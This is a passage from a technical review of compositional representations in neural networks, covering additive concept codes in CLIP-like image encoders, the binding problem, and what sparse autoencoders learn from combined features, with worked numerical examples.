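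Part of the bias may come from the output layer. A transformer gives each token a score and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities, so adding scores multiplies probabilities. If the score for token 200 is the sum of one score for each of its five symbols, its probability is exactly the product that independent factors require.

### Why the theorem still holds

These transformers succeeded without labels for the factors. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because they learn from sequences, while the theorem is about separate observations, such as unrelated pictures.

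The door-code example shows how a sequence can help identify the real factors. Let a and b be the hidden states of two Mess3 factors, numbered 0 to 2, and consider the remainders of a + b and a + 2b after division by 3. At any one moment, these remainders are as random and independent as a and b, so single tokens aren't enough to identify the real pair. But the remainders, unlike a and b, don't change independently from one step to the next. Each remainder stays the same 53.5% of the time, so if they changed independently, both would stay the same 0.535 × 0.535 = 28.6% of the time. Both actually stay the same whenever neither a nor b changes, which is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The past therefore serves the same purpose as the auxiliary label in the work of Hyvärinen and colleagues, though their setting is different.

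The theorem also does not rule out methods whose biases suit the data. Here the data come from parallel processes, and both the output layer and early training seem to favour separate factors.

The transformer doesn't solve the whole problem the theorem describes. An unsupervised method has to identify which coordinates are the factors. Shai and colleagues found the subspaces by using the true belief states, or by varying one factor at a time, and both require knowing the process that generated the data. Rotating all the activations together would keep the subspaces perpendicular and their dimensions the same, but each coordinate could then mix several factors. Shai and colleagues point out that finding such subspaces in a model trained on ordinary text, where nobody knows the true factors, would require new unsupervised tools.

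## Objects and attributes in image encoders

The five factors in Shai and colleagues' experiments came from processes the researchers wrote themselves. Photographs come with no such list, but researchers can ask a narrower question about an image encoder, a network that turns a whole picture into one vector. Is its vector for a red cube the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "cube"? Here, colour and shape are the positions, and "red" and "cube" are the concepts that fill them.

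Much of this work concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned pictures from the web so that a picture's vector points in a similar direction to its caption's vector. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its vector with the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a red cube" and "a photo of a blue cube", then picking the caption with the highest cosine similarity.

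### Estimating the parts by averaging

An encoder's vectors have an additive factorisation if

v(colour, shape) = m + a(colour) + b(shape)

where m is the same for every picture. The parts a and b can be estimated by averaging. Suppose an encoder gives these vectors for two colours and two shapes:

| | Cube | Sphere | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (5, 1) | (7, 5) | (6, 3) |
| Blue | (1, 3) | (3, 11) | (2, 7) |
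| Average | (3, 2) | (5, 8) | (4, 5) |

The overall average, m, is (4, 5). The part for red is the average of the red vectors minus m, or (6, 3) − (4, 5) = (2, −2). The part for cube is likewise (3, 2) − (4, 5) = (−1, −3). Adding both parts to m gives (5, 0) for the red cube, close to its real vector of (5, 1). The other three sums are also off by 1 in the second number, and the parts explain 95% of the variance (R² = 0.95). If the code were exactly additive, changing red to blue would shift the vector by the same amount for both shapes. Here the shift is (−4, 2) for cubes and (−4, 6) for spheres, and the estimated parts give the average of the two.

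Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) proved in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that this averaging gives the closest additive approximation. The parts are unique only because those for each attribute must sum to zero. Otherwise, one could add any vector to both colour parts and subtract it from both shape parts, and the sum of each colour and shape would stay the same.

They mostly applied the method to CLIP's vectors for captions, not pictures. One of their image sets, MIT-States, has 115 adjectives and 245 nouns, which make 28,175 captions of the form "an image of a [adjective] [noun]". When they replaced the captions' vectors with 360 averaged parts, one for each adjective and noun, CLIP matched 11.5% of the pictures to the right adjective and noun, up from 7.7% with the full captions. On a set of shoe pictures, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. The parts were therefore about as accurate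 as the full captions, but accuracy was low with both.

Some of this additivity may come from the wording, since all captions about red things contain "red". But Trager and colleagues also found a roughly additive pattern for "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", which share no words. Averaging can also remove the effect of context. In "green house", the noun affects how CLIP's encoder represents "green", but the component for green is averaged over the word's combinations with many nouns.

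### More pictures or more combinations

To find out when an image network learns an additive code, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks from scratch on pictures with two labelled attributes. Each attribute had n values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other attribute. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, the grid could be:

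| | Cube | Sphere | Cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | training | training | test |
| Green | test | training | training |
| Blue | training | test | training |

Pictures of the same combination differed in other ways, such as position or rotation, so the researchers could change the number of pictures and the number of combinations independently.

With grids of this size, the networks were almost perfect on combinations from training, but their accuracy at recognizing digits in new colours was about 78% lower. Accuracy fell much less for some attributes. In one dataset, it fell by only 3% for orientation.

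The researchers then increased n while keeping the total number of pictures fixed and withholding one combination per value, and accuracy on new combinations rose. It also rose when they kept n at its maximum and increased k. When they instead used up to four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new ones remained 60–80% lower.

We can conclude less from that last comparison than it seems, because it used k = 1. If every red object is a cube and every green one a sphere, the colour label and the shape label always agree, so the network can't learn which attribute each label refers to, however many pictures it is trained on. We therefore can't infer from this result how much extra pictures would help when k is 2 or more. In the experiments with larger n, withholding one combination per value leaves two thirds of the grid for training when n is 3 but nine tenths when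 n is 10, so the benefit could come from having more values or from training on a larger share of the grid.

The networks' internal vectors changed with the share of combinations in training:

| Share of combinations seen | Attributes readable by a linear probe | Accuracy on new combinations | Structure of the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | under 80% | near chance | colour and shape mixed |
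| 25–75% | about 100% | 60–80% | additive structure begins to appear |
| Over 75% | about 100% | over 90% in most datasets | R² above 0.8, parts for different attributes nearly perpendicular |

The probes were trained on every combination, including those the network had not seen. In the middle row, the vectors contain the attributes, but the network's own classifier often fails to identify them in a new combination. The accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the version of each network that did best on the test combinations.

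### Why two combinations per value can be enough

If the vectors are exactly additive, the six training combinations in the grid determine the other three. For example,

v(red cone) = v(red sphere) + v(green cone) − v(green sphere)

Uselis and colleagues prove that two training combinations per value are enough to determine the part that each colour and shape contributes to an image's representation, for any number n of values per attribute. Their grid gives 2n equations, one for each training combination, for 2n unknown parts. One equation follows from the others, but requiring each attribute's parts to sum to zero makes the solution unique. A linear classifier can then identify colour and ignore shape, as long as the colour parts and the shape parts span separate directions.

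The proof depends on how the grid links the combinations. Suppose red and blue occur only with cubes and spheres, while green and yellow occur only with cones and cylinders. Each color then occurs with two shapes and each shape with two colors, but no sum of the known vectors gives the vector for the red cone.

The proof assumes that the encoder's vectors are already additive, even for combinations not in its training data. It shows how little data a classifier on top of such an encoder needs. The encoder itself may need far more, since the networks in the experiments became strongly additive only when trained on over three quarters of the combinations.

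The researchers also tried to recover the parts in pretrained encoders, using two combinations per value. These encoders included CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder Meta trained on pictures without captions. In every dataset, the best encoder identified at least one attribute in new combinations with over 90% accuracy, but no encoder was perfect. CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shapes.

### When the parts have to be perpendicular

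In a follow-up, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) asked the reverse question of what an encoder's vectors must be like if classifiers do generalize to new combinations. They required a linear classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations to classify all the others correctly, and classifiers trained on different permitted sets to give exactly the same probabilities. They proved that, for attributes with two values each, the vectors must then be additive and the shifts for different attributes must be perpendicular.

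A small example shows why the angle matters. Let the blue cube be at (0, 0), and let the change from blue to red add (2, 0). If the change from cube to sphere adds (2, 1), the vectors are additive but the two shifts are not perpendicular:

| | Cube | Sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Red | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |

We can train a colour classifier on all of these except the blue sphere. Gradient descent on the usual loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which here is halfway between the blue cube and the red cube, where the first number is 1. The blue sphere is at (2, 1), so the classifier labels it red. If the change from cube to sphere added (0, 1) instead, the blue sphere would be at (0, 1) and would be labelled correctly.

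A slight tilt would not necessarily cause mistakes, but it would make the probabilities depend on which combinations were in the training set. The proof rules out such a tilt only because it requires identical probabilities. An encoder can therefore support correct answers on new combinations without meeting the condition exactly.

Uselis and colleagues then tested encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, including DINOv3. They looked only at the directions that linear probes use to read the attributes, and rescaled these so that a few strong directions would not dominate. Additive parts explained 40–60% of the variance, compared with 12–42% in a random baseline. The shifts for different attributes were close to perpendicular, with an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

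They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. The more additive an encoder's vectors were, the better the probes did on new combinations. The theory predicts this pattern, but a better encoder might be both more additive and easier to probe for some other reason. An experiment that changed only an encoder's additivity would be stronger evidence.

### Two objects in one picture

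A sum of concept vectors can represent a picture of one object, but with two objects it doesn't specify which attributes belong to which object, which is the binding problem. For example, "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" have the same sum.

The departures from additivity in the first table could solve the binding problem. Suppose the vector for a scene is the sum of the vectors for its objects, roughly as Klindt and colleagues found for the elephant and the ball. With the real vectors, the red cube and blue sphere give (5, 1) + (3, 11) = (8, 12), while the blue cube and red sphere give (1, 3) + (7, 5) = (8, 8). With the additive approximations, both scenes give (8, 10). The two scenes therefore differ only in the 5% of the variance that the additive parts miss. In a code like this, perfect additivity would help with new single objects but would make it impossible to tell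 which color belongs to which shape.

Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, found that CLIP could combine a colour and a shape for a single object, but did much worse when it had to identify which attribute belonged to which object. This could be because the encoders lose the pairing, or because CLIP fails to use it when matching pictures with captions.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested the two explanations separately. They asked CLIP to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP was right 50–58% of the time on three sets of computer-generated scenes, where guessing gives 50%. They then trained linear probes on the picture vectors alone and the caption vectors alone, with one probe for each object, such as one for the colour of the cube. The probes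 were right at least 95% of the time for pictures and 99% for captions.

The probes' success is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers compare it with a chance level of 12% for eight colours, but a probe that detects only which two colours are in the scene can guess the cube's colour correctly about half the time. They also trained control encoders to recognize the colours without linking them to objects, and probes on these encoders still scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. CLIP's 96% for pictures is well above the control, but much of the pairing in captions seems to be readable even from an encoder not trained to bind colours to objects.

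In another test, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere in pictures of many green spheres and red cubes. It was over 80% accurate with up to 35 objects. Koishigarina and colleagues take this as evidence of binding, but the classifier could also succeed if the code contained only exact totals for each color and shape, because there is one more red object than there are cubes only when the red sphere is present.

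The best evidence that the match is at fault is that adjusting it, with both encoders unchanged, raised accuracy at choosing the correct caption to 94–97% on the three sets of scenes. The researchers multiplied the caption vectors by a single learned matrix before comparing them with the picture vectors. Training included captions with swapped attributes. A matrix can't restore a pairing of object and attribute that the caption vectors don't contain, so the encoders must have preserved it, at least in these simple scenes.

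The repair helped less on photographs, raising accuracy on a test of attributes from 63% to 69%. Retraining all of CLIP with swapped captions reached only 71%. The picture encoder also seems to lose some pairings of objects with attributes in crowded scenes, since the probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Poor matching between pictures and captions therefore explains most of the failure on simple scenes, but probably not all of it elsewhere. CLIP's training does little to encourage matching the pairings, because the right caption can usually be identified from which things are present.

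### Finding concepts that can be added

Averaging requires labels for every picture. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, looked for the component concepts without labels. They noticed that existing methods could produce good directions for "white birds" and "small birds" in CLIP's vectors, but the sum of the two directions did not pick out small white birds.

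Under one definition, concept vectors are compositional if the vector for a combination is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts, with positive weights. In CLIP's vectors for labelled pictures, concepts from different attributes, such as red and sphere, were roughly perpendicular, while concepts from the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not. A method that makes all concepts perpendicular is therefore too strict, because red and blue are alternatives and their vectors never have to be added to represent one object.

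Their method, Compositional Concept Extraction, enforces perpendicularity only between attributes:

1. Look for a small subspace in which the data form tight clusters, adjusting the subspace and the clusters in turn.
2. Take the centres of the clusters as the concepts of one attribute.
3. Remove that subspace from all the vectors.
4. Repeat for the next attribute.

The clusters help identify the axes, which Locatello and colleagues showed can't be done from independence alone. If two colours lie on one axis and two shapes lie on a perpendicular axis with the same spacing, the four kinds of object form two tight groups when projected onto the colour axis, but three when projected onto the diagonal. A user still has to choose the number of attributes, the number of concepts in each and the size of the subspaces.

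To compare methods, Stein and colleagues measured how well a linear model could predict a combination, such as "red sphere", from the scores for its separate concepts. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Source of the concepts | Coloured shapes | Birds | True and false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Compositional Concept Extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
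| Principal components | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Best other method | 0.891 | 0.651 | 0.551 |

The new method did best only on the coloured shapes, where principal components were nearly as good. On birds it did much worse than the labelled averages, so better concepts existed than the ones it found. The criterion seems sound, but enforcing it doesn't ensure that a method finds the right attributes.

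### From a compositional code to new combinations

An encoder can have a compositional code and still fail on new combinations. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes behavioural systematicity, which is handling new combinations correctly, from representational systematicity, which is having representations built from reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but most benchmarks that cite it test only behaviour.

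Passing a test is weak evidence that an encoder has reusable parts if it could pass without them. Vegner and colleagues use a distinction that Robert Hadley drew in 1994. A weakly systematic system can handle familiar words in new combinations, provided that each word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. A strongly systematic system can also handle words in new positions. In the door-code example, a table of 40 digit-place pairs is enough for weak systematicity, but strong systematicity needs reusable digits and places. Tests with coloured shapes measure only weak systematicity, because red is always the colour of an object's surface and never, say, of its outline. Even a perfect score would not show that the encoder could reuse red in another position.

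Failure is equally hard to interpret. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a model that represents colour and shape separately but has a prior that blue is rare and red is common. It might label a blue circle red, even though its representation has the right parts. Vegner and colleagues describe a real case in which a transformer's activations contained the hidden variables of a task, but the transformer did not use them on new combinations. Montero and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that separating the factors in disentangled image models doesn't guarantee success on combinations missing from training.

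One explanation, which McCoy and colleagues illustrate with word2vec, is that a code may be compositional only for combinations the network has already seen. For example, an image encoder could have additive vectors for red cubes, blue cubes and red spheres because training shaped all three, yet represent blue spheres somewhere other than where the formula predicts. McCoy and colleagues offer this as a possibility in principle and leave others to test whether it applies to networks more complex than a lookup table.

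The networks that Uselis and colleagues trained from scratch in 2025 would allow such a test. The published R² values pool images of seen and unseen combinations, so a low value could mean either that the code was never additive or that it was additive only for the combinations seen in training. Estimating the parts from the seen combinations and calculating R² separately for the unseen ones would show which is true.

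The same test is harder on CLIP, because a combination withheld from a probe may still have been in the encoder's training data. But Uselis and colleagues found that most adjective-noun pairs never appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images used to train some versions of CLIP. Pictures of rare pairs, such as a melted apple, would come closer to testing whether the code extends to combinations the encoder was not trained on.

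## What sparse autoencoders learn from combined concepts

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn their own features, so unlike probes and fitted TPRs, they don't need a list of concepts and positions. These features can be single concepts, concept-at-position pairs or whole combinations, depending on the data and on how the SAE is trained.

### What the training rewards

An SAE takes an activation vector h and computes

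z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the activity of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. Training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the activities, and it pushes most of them to zero. The columns of W_dec usually have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making them longer and the activities smaller. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest activities and sets the rest to zero, instead of using an L1 penalty.

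Suppose each picture shows one object, with one of three colours and one of three shapes. The network represents the object by adding a colour vector to a shape vector, and all six vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Two different SAEs can then reconstruct every picture perfectly:

| Features | Number of features | Active per picture | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
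| Coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The vector for a red cube has length √2, so a feature that points along it needs an activity of √2. The two rows are Thorpe's compositional and local codes. The L1 penalty favours the local code, although the network uses the compositional one. An SAE with the local code would have no feature for a red cone if its training data contained no red cones. It couldn't represent a red cone as "red sphere + green cone − green sphere" either, because activities can't be negative.

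With more positions, features for whole combinations reduce the sparsity penalty more, but the SAE needs more of them. For four-digit door codes, 40 features, one for each digit in each place, give a penalty of 4, while 10,000 features for whole codes give a penalty of 2. Using 200 features for two-digit chunks gives a penalty of 2√2 ≈ 2.83. An SAE with a few hundred features might therefore learn chunks like these instead of single digits or whole codes.

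A top-k SAE limits the number of active features instead of penalising their total strength. If k is 1, it can only reconstruct the pictures with coloured-shape features. If k is 2, either set of features works. If a picture has red at strength 1 and cube at strength 0.5, the separate features have an L1 penalty of 1.5, but an SAE with all 15 features could use "red cube" at 0.71 and "red" at 0.5, for a total of 1.21. The L1 penalty is therefore still lower for the mixture, whereas the top-k limit favours neither solution because both use two features.

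### Composed and absorbed features

Researchers had worried about this before 2024. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) tried to demonstrate it in toy networks with two hidden dimensions, using data made of combined features. In the comments, a reader objected that the first dataset's true features were not the intended ones, and one of the post's authors agreed that the SAE wasn't really learning composed features there. The second dataset filled a square evenly, so its main directions were the diagonals rather than the sides. The arithmetic above still holds, but these experiments are weak evidence for it, because we can't show that an SAE has learned the wrong features without being sure which ones are right.

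Also in 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a related problem, feature absorption, using the task of identifying a word's first letter. An SAE may have a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S but doesn't activate on "short". The feature for "short" has absorbed the S direction, so the SAE can reconstruct the word with one active feature instead of two. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the L1 penalty again falls from 2 to 1.41.

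Absorption is harder to prevent than the composed features in the colour example, because it doesn't require any extra features. The word "short" always begins with S, so its feature can include the first letter without losing anything. An SAE that merges colour with shape needs nine features instead of six, because a red object is not always a cube.

### When sparse coding recovers the parts

Klindt and colleagues give a condition from compressed sensing for recovering features. If at most K of N features are active at once, the activation vector needs more than K log(N/K) entries, up to a constant factor. For the 40 digit-place features, N = 40 and K = 4, which gives 4 × ln 10 ≈ 9.2. For the 10,000 whole codes, N = 10,000 and K = 1, which gives ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. The two values agree for any number of places n and possible digits k, since n ln k = ln kⁿ, so we can't use this condition to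 predict which of the two sets of features an SAE will learn.

It also assumes that the feature directions are known, whereas an SAE has to learn them. Classical sparse coding alternates between finding the best activities for each input and improving the directions, but the first step is slow. An SAE replaces it with a single weighted sum and a ReLU, which is much faster but less accurate.

The problem arises with just three features in two dimensions. Let their directions be A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), and let only one be active at a time, at any strength. A search over the three directions always finds the active one. But B is 0.6A + 0.8C, so any weights that produce a positive response to B must also produce one to A or C. That feature, if strong enough, will then activate the unit for B. Klindt and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that SAEs fall short of optimal recovery,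 and report that SAEs with a more complex encoder recover features better.

Another approach is to ask what features SAEs of different sizes should share. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, whose directions are different enough to tell apart. They prove that no other list of features can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active at a time, and that a shorter list needs at least 2K active features for some activations.

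The proof does not rule out the nine coloured shapes, which need only one active feature where the atoms need two. It requires every set of K atoms to occur together, and to do so at many different strengths. In the example, red and blue never occur together on one object, and the strengths never vary. Many combinatorial codes also fail the first requirement, because each position holds only one concept.

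Their second result, the recovery principle, fits such codes better. An SAE that is too small for all the atoms and allows K active features should still recover the most common atoms if strengths vary continuously and any atom often occurs without any given other one. Colours and shapes of varying strength could meet these conditions. However, if an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the proof covers only on the order of √m atoms for an SAE with m features, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

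Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, using top-k SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results count against the common view that SAE features are unstable and simply become narrower as SAEs grow.

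However, two directions count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, and the directions for "red cube" and "red" have a similarity of 0.707. An equal mixture of two concepts would therefore count as a match for one of them. Matching features by when they are active is stricter in this case, since "red" and "red cube" have a correlation of only 0.5 when all nine coloured shapes are equally common. By that measure, 60% of the features persisted in one model and 66% in the other, which is better evidence of stability. But a combination that is common in the training text could also persist, so a stable feature isn't necessarily a single concept.

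The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting should return in larger SAEs. The table shows how often the feature for words beginning with "a" was active on words with four particular beginnings:

| Features in the SAE | ab- | ah- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" contain part of the direction for "a". In the last row, the SAE has a feature for "a" as well as one for each longer beginning. But the largest SAE could use 128 active features at a time, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use 128 too, the dip disappeared. The number of active features therefore seems to matter more here than the total number.

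Their account of hierarchies also partly rules out absorption by assumption. Absorption subtracts the specific feature's activity from the general feature's. They allow the specific feature to be stronger than the general one, and the result would then be negative, which an SAE can't represent. Absorption remains possible if the general feature, "begins with S", is always at least as strong as the specific feature, "short".

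An SAE could also represent the beginning "ab" with two features, one for "a" in first place and one for "b" in second place. The feature for "b" in second place would be active on both "about" and "obey". Peng and colleagues scored features for whole beginnings, so their results don't show whether the SAE has such a feature.

### Building an SAE from a TPR

Zhang and McCoy also tested SAEs on their sentences about actors and chefs, in which 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs make 159 word-role pairs. They compared ordinary top-k SAEs with a supervised SAE, trained with a label for each pair, and an SAE constructed directly from a fitted TPR.

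They scored each feature by how often it is more active on a sentence with its pair than on one without it, counting ties as half. A feature unrelated to the pair would score 50%. The averages were:

| Model | Top-k | Supervised | Built from a TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 72.5% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 80.8% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 92.6% | 97.3% | 99.98% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.0% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
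| Qwen3 8B | 94.1% | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

This score penalizes narrow features much more than broad ones. A feature that is active only when the doctor is the subject and the verb is "see" would be inactive on four fifths of the sentences with a doctor as subject, and would score 60% for the pair "doctor as subject". But a feature that responds equally to ten nouns as subject would score 94% for each of them. The top-k scores for the language models are therefore compatible with features for groups of words. A top-k SAE's score is also averaged over its features rather than over the 159 pairs, so it could be high even if some pairs had no feature.

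The three language models in the bottom half of the table may have higher top-k scores partly because of how Zhang and McCoy chose the SAEs. They picked the SAEs with the best feature scores on validation data for the language models, but picked ones that balanced sparsity and reconstruction for the embedding models.

The constructed SAE uses the same steps and symbols as their constructed probes. The feature for filler f in role j has the encoder weights (W⁺)ᵀ(uⱼ⊗f). With a bias that cancels b, its activity is

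ReLU(fᵀ E uⱼ)

where E is the recovered table of filler-role products. The decoder is the pseudoinverse of the encoder.

Take the earlier table for "A first, B second", from which unbinding recovers A = (2, 1) and B = (0, 3). The four features then have these activities:

| Feature | Calculation | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| A first | (2, 1) · (2, 1) | 5 |
| B first | (2, 1) · (0, 3) | 3 |
| A second | (0, 3) · (2, 1) | 3 |
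| B second | (0, 3) · (0, 3) | 9 |

The features for the two absent pairs are also active, because A and B are not perpendicular. This doesn't lower their scores. "A first" has an activity of 5 when A is first and 3 when B is first, so it still ranks the lists correctly. But the construction doesn't make the features sparse, since the ReLU removes only negative values. The constructed SAEs explained 96% of the variance on average.

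The formula contains one vector for each noun and one for each role, but the SAE needs a separate feature for each noun in each role, because its decoder can add fixed directions but can't multiply one feature by another. With only 85 features, one for each of the 77 nouns, five verbs and three roles, the decoder would add the same four directions for "doctor", "lawyer", "subject" and "object" whether the doctor was the subject or the object, so the two sentences would look the same. The noun and the role are still separate factors in the encoder weights uⱼ⊗f, but a user who sees only a list of features wouldn't know that two of them share a noun.

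Like the constructed probes, these SAEs would work just as well if the 159 pairs had unrelated vectors.

### Duplicated and hidden features

Wattenberg and Viégas predicted in 2024 that SAEs would learn several features for the same concept, which they called echo features. Suppose a network uses additive matrix binding, x + Ay. If v is the direction for a concept in first place, Av is its direction in second place. When A is a random matrix, the two directions are almost perpendicular, so an SAE is likely to learn them as unrelated features. With m concepts and two places, it would find 2m features.

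Echoes could make it harder to control a model. If a layer adds information about the previous word to the vector for the current word, that vector has one direction for a toxic current word and another for a toxic previous word. A probe could detect toxic text using either direction or both. But the next word might depend much more on one of them, so the best direction for detecting toxicity could be a poor one for reducing it. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this may be why several studies found that the best vectors for prediction differed from the best ones for control.

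They also suggest testing for a shared code by looking for a single matrix that maps many features to their duplicates. The matrix would be strong evidence only if it also worked on features left out of the fit, because for activation vectors with M entries, some matrix maps any M linearly independent directions to any M others.

An SAE can also fail to find some of the information in a network, which is called dark matter. If a network multiplies two sets of m features, there can be m² combinations, and many will be too rare for the SAE to learn. For example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to have a feature while "inspiring architecture" is not. If each concept occurs independently in one text in a thousand, they occur together in only one in a million.

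SAEs could miss Feng and Steinhardt's binding IDs for a different reason. Wattenberg and Viégas note that an ID only has to match its partner and differ from the other IDs in the prompt, so it could be an arbitrary vector that changes from text to text. An SAE would then have nothing stable to learn. Later work found that the IDs largely follow order of mention, which makes this less likely.

A TPR can help with rare pairs because it predicts their vectors from their parts. In a second test on small networks that copy or reverse lists, Zhang and McCoy left six symbol-place pairs out of the fit. When lists contained at least one of these pairs, the decoder still produced the right output from the TPR's vector 94% of the time on average. The lowest figure was 82%, for a copying GRU. An SAE built from such a fit could include a feature for a pair that never occurred in its data, which an ordinary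 SAE cannot learn.

### Whether the features add up

If a list of features describes the parts of an input, adding a concept should add features without removing the existing ones. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, first tested this on artificial data made from 70 known features. When two of these known features occurred together, a sufficiently wide sparse autoencoder (SAE) activated roughly the same SAE features as it did for each one separately.

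Experiments on language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for the shovel should stay active. But adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the features that had been active at the noun, and the share rose with each adjective.

The pattern was broadly the same in Matryoshka SAEs, a multi-level design partly meant to reduce absorption. So absorption, in which a feature for yellow shovels would replace the one for shovels, may not explain it. Many of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, up to about 60% of them in the middle of the network. At the noun, most of these features were only slightly below their threshold.

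The result shows that the set of active features is sensitive to context, but it's less clear that the concepts don't add up. The adjective also changes the word before the noun and the noun's place in the sentence. A feature for "follows the word a" should switch off even in a perfectly additive code. The measure also counts a barely active feature as much as a strong one. Comparing adjectives with inserted words that don't describe the object would help to separate these effects. (Top-k SAEs would fail the test by design, because the number of active features is fixed and a new one has to displace an old one.)

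In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested whether the effects of features on a model's output are additive. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features and removed different subsets of them from the activation. They measured the output for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted a formula to 256 of them and tested it on the other 128. The simplest formula adds up a separate effect for each feature. Their main measure is the share of the variance that this formula fails to explain.

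The share of variance that an additive formula leaves unexplained can be small even when features interact considerably. Suppose keeping feature A alone raises a score from 0 to 1, keeping B alone does the same, and keeping both raises it to 3. The joint effect is 50% larger than the sum of the separate effects. But the best additive formula predicts −0.25 for keeping neither feature, 1.25 for keeping either one alone, and 2.75 for keeping both, which leaves only 5% of the variance unexplained.

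Across three models and six tasks, the additive formula left less unexplained for SAE features than for randomly rotated versions of the same directions. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it left 2% unexplained for SAE features and 12% for the rotated directions. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of directions matters, not just the subspace they span.

The rotated versions are not quite a fair comparison, though. Removing SAE features multiplies each feature's contribution by 0 or 1, so the multipliers and their squares have the same sum. The rotations preserve both sums. If one multiplier ends up between 0 and 1, another must therefore be below 0 or above 1. The rotated edits give some features strengths that removing features never would, and this alone may make the model respond less regularly.

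Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and task. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The additive formula did much worse in an experiment on steering with combined features on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the pair terms raised the correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Individual effects therefore predict outputs well in many simple tasks, but they aren't reliable when someone edits several features at once. The interactions arise in the layers after the edit, so they don't by themselves mean that the SAE has found the wrong features.

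### Giving the SAE a structure in advance

One way to avoid composed and absorbed features is to specify which features the SAE should learn. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-2 without labels, then trained it further with one feature reserved for each relation on a list, such as a person's birth date or university. Ten thousand other features were free to represent everything else. Extra terms in the loss make each reserved feature respond to its own relation and discourage the free features from carrying the same information.

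With six relations, turning on a different reserved feature changed which fact GPT-2 gave in 94.8% of cases. A reserved feature such as "university" marks a position but doesn't identify the concept there. The method needs a complete list of relations and labelled questions for each. Yang and colleagues point out that the neat match between features and relations comes from their training objective and doesn't necessarily reflect how GPT-2 organizes the information.

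In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) go further and drop the encoder. They list the concepts, such as blond hair, blue eyes or a boat, in each prompt for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They give each concept a block of ten learned numbers, which is the same in every prompt that contains the concept. A decoder learns to rebuild the prompt's embedding from these blocks.

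They trained it on about 1,500 prompts and left out some combinations, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. They then replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair and inspected more than 50 of the resulting images, all of which had the right hair colour. They acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image.

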